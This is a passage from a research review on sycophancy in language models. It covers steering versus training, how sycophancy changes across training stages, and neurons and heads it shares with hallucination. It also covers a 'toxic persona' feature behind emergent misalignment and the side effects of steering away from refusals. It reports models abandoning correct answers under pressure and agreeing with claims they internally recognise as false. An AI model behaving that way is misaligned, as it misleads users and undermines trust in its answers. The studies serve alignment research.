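A direction that detects sycophancy almost perfectly may still be of little use for changing it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that recognized sycophancy from the activations of one layer of Gemma-3-4B with 99.6% accuracy. Steering those activations barely changed how often the model abandoned correct answers (41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering), but steering a small set of attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering attention heads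 lowered the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering a whole layer's activations lowered it to 44.2%, no better than adding random directions.

### Would training separate them too?

Successful steering shows that researchers can change one behavior without the other at particular layers and strengths while the weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, which the model uses for every kind of prompt, so behaviors that researchers can steer separately may still change together in training.

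A simplified layer helps show when this would happen. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get its activations, and suppose we measure each behavior by how far those activations extend along its direction, $w_A$ or $w_B$. For one prompt that elicits each behavior, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to $W$ is

$$g_A \cdot g_B = (w_A \cdot w_B)(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

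If the directions are perpendicular, this is zero, and a small training step on this layer against A does not change B. If they are nearly parallel and the inputs are similar, the step reduces both A and B.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers but nearly perpendicular at layer 25. Training all the layers to reduce sycophantic agreement might therefore reduce genuine agreement too, even though steering at a later layer can change one without the other. Training only the later layers might work better. The steering directions are only a rough guide, because they may not match the directions that matter for training at the same layers. None of these steering studies tested these possibilities by training a model.

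*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an experiment closer to training, because it permanently changed a model's weights. The researchers removed a small set of weights from Llama-3.1-8B to make it less sycophantic, then tested whether it also gave less inflated feedback on users' work. The average score for overly positive feedback barely changed, from 49.4 to 49.9. It rose for math and fell for arguments and poems. Instructing the original model not to be sycophantic lowered the average to 25.3 or 34.9, depending on the wording, so inflated feedback was not especially hard to reduce.

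### When sycophancy appears in training

A few developers publish their models at every stage of training, which lets researchers see how ordinary training affects each kind of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The table averages their published results across the three families.

| | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
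|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Fine-tuning made all three models less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to echo opinions and validate users. These opposite changes are better evidence than the steering results that training can separate different kinds of sycophancy. Pretrained models aren't designed for conversation, so the researchers had to prompt them differently on the advice test and discard many incoherent answers, which makes the exact changes uncertain.

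Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is surprising, since 89% of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. But it fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training increases agreement only where agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards.

A lower rate of abandoned answers doesn't necessarily mean that the user has less influence on the model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate a suggestion's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. They call the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one the *gap*, and the amount by which the suggestion reduces it the *push*:

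$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. For instance, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20% has a gap of about 1.1, so a push of 2 changes its answer. If training raises the first probability to 98% and lowers the second to 1%, the gap grows to about 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer.

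Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how strongly 13 versions of models from five families preferred their own answers and how strongly suggestions swayed them. Training after pretraining made the models' preference for their own answers two to twenty times larger, usually with little gain in accuracy. The models therefore changed their answers less often, although suggestions swayed them about as strongly as before. A developer could easily mistake this stronger preference for reduced sycophancy, but it also makes the model harder to correct.

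In one study, two kinds of sycophancy appeared at different stages of training. Pretrained models already shifted their answers toward a claim in the question and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training made some of these differences larger but rarely reversed them. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the same suggestion had more influence before and after this later training.

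Giving in during a conversation mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the pretrained models usually kept their answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 changed about a quarter.

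This seems to conflict with the high rate Yang and colleagues found for pretrained models, but their test used written arguments, some with reasons and citations, and let the models answer freely. The training stage responsible also varies between models. In Tülu 3, giving in to a bare objection was most common after fine-tuning and fell during preference training, while in OLMo-2 it rose through both stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training can also pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the training answers, even when the data looks neutral.

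Ideally, a model would keep an answer it is confident in when the user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a reliable source than to an unreliable one, and change its answer more readily when it is less confident. Yao and colleagues found each of these behaviors in at least one model, but none showed all three.

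## Do different bad behaviors share parts of the network?

Even if sycophancy is several behaviors, one of them could share parts of the network with a different fault, such as hallucination. Researchers have found neurons and attention heads that affect more than one fault, and features that seem to represent whole characters with many bad habits. But one part can contribute to two behaviors in different ways, so a developer can't tell from a shared part alone whether training against one behavior will change the other.

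### A few neurons that predict hallucination

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron calculates one number, its activity, from the activations it receives, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the layer's output. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that behave differently when a model makes up an answer.

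The researchers asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions with ten right answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. They measured, at the words that stated the answer, the size of each neuron's vector relative to the layer's whole output. They then fitted a classifier to predict hallucinations from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

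The H-Neurons made up about one in 100,000 to one in 3,000 neurons, depending on the model. On new trivia questions, where guessing would be right half the time, they detected hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy in six models. Equal numbers of random neurons reached 56–68%. The H-Neurons also worked on biomedical questions (66–76%) and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist.

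The neurons may be responding partly to how obscure a question is, since the questions a model always gets wrong are probably about less familiar things than the ones it always gets right.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models wrote. They expected this to affect more than hallucination, because they suspected the neurons produce *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when it is false or unsafe. On this view, a model makes up an answer because the user asked for one.

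The researchers tested four kinds of over-compliance. The models received questions with false premises, such as one about cats' feathers, questions with false background information, and harmful requests worded to get around refusals. In the sycophancy test, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Turning the neurons up generally made all four kinds of behavior more common, and turning them down made the behaviors less common. The effect was about a quarter steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. But it wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose at first and then fell as the factor increased.

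This is the most direct evidence that hallucination and sycophancy share neurons, but it depends on what counts as a fault. Gao and colleagues count following false background information as over-compliance. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses questions from the same dataset, counts *not* following that information as hallucination. A change that improves the first score should therefore worsen the second.

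### Do the neurons date from pretraining?

To find out when the neurons became useful for detecting hallucinations, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had fitted to chat models and applied them to the pretrained versions. The classifiers still beat chance in all six models on all three datasets. On trivia, they scored above 0.86 for both Mistral models, where 0.5 is chance.

They also compared each neuron's weights before and after the later stages of training. In most of the models, the H-Neurons had changed less than the average neuron. In Mistral-Small their average rank was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is the least changed neuron.

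So these neurons could already predict hallucinations before anyone trained the models to answer politely. This fits Kalai and colleagues' proof that pretraining generally produces some false statements. The finding is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the tests on the pretrained models covered only hallucination. Later training can also give a neuron a new effect without changing its own weights, by changing the parts of the network that receive its output.

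### Are these the right neurons?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it. They could again predict hallucinations from the neurons they found. The Gemma classifier scored 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on ordinary web questions.

Silencing the selected neurons as a group also had a statistically significant effect, which silencing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce. But the effect was small. With its nine selected neurons silenced, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas we would expect it to rise if the neurons cause hallucinations. Accuracy may have fallen because the grading counted "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that guessed less would score lower. The neurons may also do something useful, and the researchers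 did not test whether silencing them damaged the model's general abilities.

The evidence that hallucination happens in these particular neurons was much weaker. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. Refitting the classifier on resampled data often selected different neurons. The classifiers for biomedical and web questions had no selected neurons in common, yet each worked better than chance on the other's questions.

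A small example shows why. The classifier gives each neuron $j$ a weight $\theta_j$ and minimizes its prediction error plus a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but A's signal is 10% larger. Any weights that satisfy $1.1\,\theta_A + \theta_B = 1$ then give the same predictions.

| Weights | $\theta_A$ | $\theta_B$ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
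|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both equally | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The penalty on absolute values is lowest when A gets all the weight, so B looks irrelevant. If B's signal were slightly larger in another sample, B would get all the weight instead. A penalty on squares would spread the weight over both. When Cavus and colleagues tried that penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked near the top on any dataset.

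A sparse fit selects one neuron from each group of similar neurons, and that neuron can predict a behavior because it resembles the ones responsible. A developer who retrained only the selected neurons could therefore leave many similar ones unchanged. Cavus and colleagues did not test sycophancy, so their results support a link between the neurons and hallucination but not between hallucination and sycophancy.

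Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, got less favorable results. Across five models, classifiers averaged 0.78 in the subject they were trained on and 0.56 in other subjects. Multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 changed the hallucination rate by less than one percentage point. However, some of the subjects were tasks such as labeling the tone of financial news or spotting insecure code, and a wrong label is not much like a made-up fact. Vaddi and Vaddi also measured only accuracy, so the neurons could still affect over-compliance.

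### Noticing a falsehood and agreeing with it

Attention heads may be a better place to look for a link between sycophancy and deception. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the heads in twelve models by how much their output changed when a user suggested a wrong answer instead of a right one. Pandey then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user involved. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, while chance would produce an overlap of about one head.

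Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but it mostly measures how a model reacts to a false statement. A third ranking came from prompts that told the model to lie, which is closer to deception. This ranking overlapped less with the sycophancy ranking in most models. The overlap ranged from 25% to 74% across the seven models tested.

The shared heads seem to help keep a model from agreeing with false claims. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging whether statements were true barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This model, at least, can agree with a false claim even when it can still classify the claim as false.

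Agreement on opinions used many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, so two behaviors can share a head without sharing a direction. Baez and colleagues found much the same for opinion and factual sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Gemma-3-12B.

### One character with many faults

A model's faults may also come from a character it is imitating. Pretraining text is full of characters, and a model that can tell a con artist from a careful doctor will predict their next words better. It might therefore learn which traits, including bad ones, go together in people.

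Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they added each feature to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misbehave.

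The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm.

On this account, training on bad car advice makes such advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it. That character would also recommend crimes, so the model starts recommending them too. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. A reward is a single number that carries little information about how to misbehave in general, so the character probably existed before this training.

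*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds some support. The study extracted directions for "evil" from a model at different points in pretraining and added each one to a finished chat model, OLMo 3. Directions from the first 2 trillion tokens mostly had no significant effect. The one from about 6 trillion tokens raised the chat model's evil score, as rated by an AI judge, by 19.9 points. Later directions had a smaller effect, but a usable direction existed before fine-tuning.

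The toxic persona doesn't explain every bad behavior. Steering GPT-4o toward it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also had different mixes of faults, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. This fits the results from EMERGE, where a single misalignment score left much of the variation between behaviors unexplained.

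### Do the traits move together inside the model?

A *persona vector* is a steering direction for one trait, and researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) did this for eight traits after training models on wrong answers in four subjects. The models moved furthest along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they moved further along these three when the answers were more wrong.

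These traits may share parts of the network, or they may only have appeared together in the training data. When the researchers ran that data through the original model, the same three traits already stood out. Training on wrong answers that express doubt would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers measured the shifts in the model's activations on neutral questions, so the shifts may not match how often the model lies or overstates its confidence.

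A persona vector can also contain more than the trait in its name. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) broke the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination into simpler features. No single feature closely matched a whole vector (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). The evil and hallucination vectors shared one of their top ten features, which represents elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose. A model that only began to write more dramatically could therefore seem to move toward both traits.

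### Side effects of steering

Siu and colleagues' *SteeringSafety* measures behavior instead of comparing directions. They used five steering methods on three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to make them stop refusing harmful requests, hallucinate less, or show less social bias. They then tested other behaviors, including sycophancy, which they did not steer directly.

Their measure of side effects, which they call *entanglement*, is

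$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on bystander test $d$ before and after steering. If one of four bystanders changes by 10 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 5 points. Improvements count as much as harm, because the squares remove the sign.

The table averages the results over models and methods, in percentage points. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful.

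| Bystander | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (target) | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | (target) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Changes for the worse made up 84% of the total change across all the tests, measured in squared points, and 99% of the effect of removing refusals on social behaviors. The social behaviors include sycophancy, claiming to have human traits, favoring the developer's own products and trying to keep the user talking. Sycophancy and trying to keep the user talking got significantly worse when the researchers removed refusals.

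Siu and colleagues' description of social behaviors as the most vulnerable holds mainly when the target is refusal. Steering against hallucination disturbed moral judgment more than social behaviors, and steering against bias disturbed the two about equally. The social tests were small, with about 110 prompts each, and the score is based on squares, so random changes can only increase it. But random changes can't explain a change of 12.9 points that was almost entirely harmful.

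The benchmark doesn't establish why sycophancy was so vulnerable. Siu and colleagues suggest *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so moving the activations along one also shifts them slightly along others. This could produce side effects of any kind, but it doesn't explain why reasoning hardly changed. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may also go along with users more generally. That would fit Gao and colleagues' idea of over-compliance, though nobody has checked whether the same neurons are involved.

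### When the same change has opposite effects

Steering one behavior often affected another differently in different models, which shouldn't happen if the two share a direction in every model. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning, with shifts of up to 28% and 25% respectively. Removing refusals badly damaged Llama's moral judgment and made it more biased, but had little effect on Qwen's moral judgment or bias.

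Even within Llama, the result depended on how the researchers found the steering direction. Two methods made Llama less likely to make up facts. One of them also made it less likely to contradict or go beyond the text in its prompt, while the other made it more likely to do so. Some of the apparent links between behaviors may therefore result from the particular steering direction used, not from the behaviors themselves.

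Side effects also depend on when the steering applies. Siu and colleagues tried steering only on prompts that resembled the target behavior. For refusals, this worked as well as their strongest unrestricted steering, with much smaller side effects. But Llama still became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests when they used this method to steer it away from contradicting its prompt.

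### What would a shared part mean for training?

Sharing a neuron, sharing a direction and sharing a persona have different consequences for a developer who wants to change only one behavior.

Take a neuron with input weights $u$ and output weights $v$. For an input $x$, its activity is $a = u \cdot x$ (ignoring the nonlinear step in real neurons), and it adds $av$ to the layer's output. If we measure behaviors A and B along directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, the neuron contributes $a(v\cdot w_A)$ to A and $a(v\cdot w_B)$ to B. Turning its activity down shrinks both contributions. Training can instead change $u$ or $v$, and the inner products between the two behaviors' gradients are different for each:

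$$\text{input weights: } (v\cdot w_A)(v\cdot w_B)(x_A\cdot x_B)$$

$$\text{output weights: } a_A a_B\,(w_A\cdot w_B)$$

Suppose $v = (1, 1)$, $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, 1)$. The neuron contributes equally to both behaviors, so training its input weights against A also reduces B on similar prompts. But $w_A$ and $w_B$ are perpendicular, so training its output weights can reduce A alone, for instance by changing $v$ to $(0, 1)$. Turning H-Neurons up and down could therefore change hallucination and sycophancy together even if a developer could train them apart.

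Two behaviors are harder to train apart when they share a direction. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the same, the gradients overlap for both sets of weights whenever the prompts are similar. The developer would have to teach the model to use the direction on some prompts and not on others, which is roughly what steering only on selected prompts does.

A shared persona implies the broadest effect, because training on good answers about one subject should weaken the character's bad habits in others. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained a GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned for another 35 steps. Afterward, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned if the new training used secure code, and 0.5% if it used correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so suppressing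 the character seems to have left part of the original habit in place.

Pandey's results show that training can change a behavior a lot while the shared heads remain. Meta's updated training of Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy to about a tenth of its level in Llama-3.1-70B, yet sycophancy and recognizing false statements still shared 71% of their top heads, down from 79%. Pandey's preference training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B, and detectors built for one of the two tasks still worked about as well on the other. The detectors measure activations, not how often the models lie, so this doesn't show that the models lied as often as before.

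## Can sycophancy be removed without harming good behavior?

Developers want to stop models from giving in to users who are wrong while keeping them open to correction. A model that never changed its answers would meet only the first goal. Many developers also want models to stay kind, which may be difficult if kindness and sycophancy are linked.

### Giving in and updating

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues separate two reasons a model might change its answer. In *unsupported yielding*, it abandons a correct answer because the user objects without giving any evidence. In *rational updating*, it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The two rates are

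$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{answers correct at first}}$$

$$R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it abandons 42 of those 60 answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 70%. If it corrects 24 of the other 40 after reading evidence, its updating rate is 60%. An ideal model would have a yielding rate of 0% and an updating rate of 100%. A model that never changes its answers would score 0% on both, so the yielding rate alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the ideal model.

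The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, AQuA has math word problems, and EX-FEVER has claims to label true or false. The user applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" The user provided evidence as a short reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

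Before new training, average yielding rates ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. The models updated on 54–64% of their wrong answers when they saw a reference note. When the same note came as the user's opinion, they updated 7–15 percentage points less often.

### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues then used preference training on two sets of answer pairs. In one set, the better answer stayed correct under pressure. In the other, it used evidence to fix a mistake. They trained models on either set alone or on both.

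The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B as changes in percentage points. In a good result, yielding falls and updating rises.

| Dataset | Trained on | Yielding | Updating (reference note) | Updating (user's opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
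| EX-FEVER | Pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure made the model much worse at using evidence. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both behaviors.

The pressure pairs may explain the damage, because in all of them the model's first answer was correct. A model could do well on them by learning never to change an answer, without learning anything about evidence. This would hurt most on a task like EX-FEVER, where the only way to correct a mistake is to switch from "true" to "false" or back. The model could also have learned to discount users' opinions. That would fit the AQuA results, where updating fell much further when the note was presented as the user's opinion. The researchers did not test either explanation.

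Adding the evidence pairs breaks the association between being questioned and being right. This helped a great deal. The next table gives counts of the results across all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

| Trained on | Achieved its goal | Achieved it with no trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 12 | 3 |
| Evidence | 13 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 9 |

Trade-offs remained in seven of the 16 combinations after training on both. Any worsening counted as a trade-off, so some were tiny. Gemma-3-4B on EX-FEVER, for example, yielded 15.4 points less but was counted because one of its updating scores fell by half a point. Fine-tuning on only the better answer from each pair gave similar results, with trade-offs in six of the 16.

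Qwen3-8B had the least room to improve, and preference training to resist pressure made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. When the training used both kinds of pairs, it still yielded more on three of the four.

The test is also easier than real conversations because pressure always pushed toward a wrong answer and evidence always supported the right one. A model could do well by trusting anything that looked like a reference note. The researchers did not test false or conflicting evidence, so a user with a convincing but wrong note might still fool a model that scores well on both measures.

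### When the user is right but gives no evidence

Users often correct a model without citing anything. The model then has to judge the correction by what it already knows, because a good correction and a bad one can have the same wording.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether models trained against sycophancy still accept valid corrections. It used 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27–47% of these corrections. A reinforcement learning method that trained the models' reasoning kept acceptance at 65–80% while making them resist wrong suggestions. When Llama 2 was simply asked to reason step by step, it accepted 75% of valid corrections but resisted wrong suggestions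 poorly, perhaps because it could find reasons to agree with either kind of suggestion.

An earlier paper, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), found the same pattern. Models trained only to resist persuasion largely lost the ability to accept correct answers, and models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. Three separate experiments now suggest that much of the damage comes from one-sided training data, which developers can fix.

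### Do yielding and updating use the same parts?

One-sided data can't explain the trade-offs that remained after balanced training. Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence depend on the same parts of the network. To test this, they estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed when pressure or evidence changed the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one. They then compared the top 50 contributors for each behavior.

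On TruthfulQA, the two behaviors shared 32–45 of their top 50 neurons and 26–35 of their top 50 heads, depending on the model. Across all four datasets, the neuron overlap ranged from 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The steering directions were also similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

Some of this similarity probably comes from the method, because the researchers compared both pressure and evidence with a conversation that had no second message. Any follow-up message, even an irrelevant one, might activate some of the same parts of the model. Neurons that help write out the chosen answer would also appear in both lists. Comparing against a neutral follow-up message would show how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

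Neuron overlap only partly predicts the trade-offs. PopQA had the lowest average overlap (about 60%), and balanced training worked there without a trade-off in three of the four models. AQuA had the highest (about 80%), and balanced training worked without a trade-off in only one. But the pattern doesn't hold across models. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B had the most overlap and Qwen3-8B the least, yet Gemma was among the easiest models to train and Qwen was the hardest.

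### Removing the shared part of a steering direction

If two directions overlap, researchers can remove the overlap before steering. This is called *orthogonalizing* the directions, and it is the same operation as removing the shared part of a training gradient. For a yielding direction $v_y$ and an updating direction $v_u$, the part of $v_y$ that remains is

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_u \rVert^2}\, v_u$$

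The result is perpendicular to $v_u$.

Ma and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA in 36 settings, steering each of the four models at a whole layer, selected heads or selected neurons to change yielding, updating or both. They called a setting *selective* if yielding did not increase and updating improved for both versions of the evidence. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from five to ten.

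That gain is small. The TruthfulQA test set had only 120 questions, and each rate used only some of them, so a 1.3-point rise in updating amounts to one question. In at least six of the ten selective settings, one or both of the updating gains were that small. The number of selective settings rose in three models but fell from two to one in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's best result came from a direction the researchers had not orthogonalized.

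### Does steering against sycophancy reduce all agreement?

Steering could also damage a model's good habit of agreeing with true claims. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this in Llama-3-8B by presenting both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user might say in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is probably going along with the user. Agreement with one side isn't enough to show sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it seemed to have a stable preference for books.

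Buchan then steered the model along the direction from agreement to disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. Both rates had started above 90%, so the difference doesn't come from one having more room to fall.

The steering therefore affected both sycophancy and honest agreement, but it affected sycophancy much more. The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement were clearly different, yet the steering direction overlapped equally with both. Buchan found that the more readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic, the more the steering reduced its agreement (a correlation of 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics). One possible explanation is that the model's answers on matters of taste were less firmly fixed, so the same amount of steering changed more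 of them.

This is stronger evidence of a side effect than the arithmetic test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, where agreement with true claims was already at its ceiling. But it comes from one small model, which almost never agreed with false facts before steering, so the test couldn't measure any improvement on false facts.

### Can a skeptical character do the same job?

Researchers don't necessarily need a direction built from examples of sycophancy to reduce it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used existing directions for playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Other researchers had extracted these by comparing a model in each role with the same model in its default style. Kelkar and colleagues added the directions to Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3-32B and asked the models philosophy questions in which the user had already stated an opinion.

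On average, the three directions reduced the models' preference for the user's answer 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. Preference here means the gap between the log probabilities of the two answers. The effect on the models' actual answers was less consistent.

| | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers before steering | 59.7% | 84% |
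| Change with sycophancy direction (points) | −8.9 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |

Random directions of the same size also reduced Qwen's preference for the user's answer, about 40% as much as the three roles did. Some of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. Random directions had little effect in Gemma.

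Steering that made Qwen disagree with everything would be no improvement, so the researchers also gave it eight true and eight false factual claims. They tested it with no steering and with the skeptic, judge and purpose-built directions, and in each case all 16 replies contained the correct fact. With the devil's advocate direction, three of the 16 replies didn't settle whether the claim was true.

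The user was right only eight times in this test, which is too few to show that skepticism preserves accuracy when the user is right. The AI grader also checked only whether the correct fact appeared in the reply, not whether the model agreed with the user. The test doesn't show any advantage over the purpose-built direction either, since that direction did just as well.

A role's name is also an unreliable guide to its effect on sycophancy. Steering toward a peacekeeper or a collaborator did not reliably make the models more sycophantic. Steering toward a scientist role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from that role reduced it.

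### Does training for warmth make models sycophantic?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained models for a good quality, warmth, to see whether sycophancy followed. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real user conversations, telling it to make them warmer but keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the warm replies.

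The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests, by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The increases of 10 to 30 points cited in the abstract are well above these averages.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user said.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
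|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A warm model was especially likely to agree if a sad user said the Earth was flat. The warm models made 11 points more errors when users stated false beliefs, but they also made about seven points more on plain questions, so only about four points were linked to the user being wrong. Warmth training seems to have reduced accuracy in general and also increased sycophancy.

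Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

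As the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, neutral "cold" style and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and the kind of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore didn't have to cause the increase in errors, at least in larger models. The cold replies were also meant to be concise, so they may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth.

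### Is warmth really to blame?

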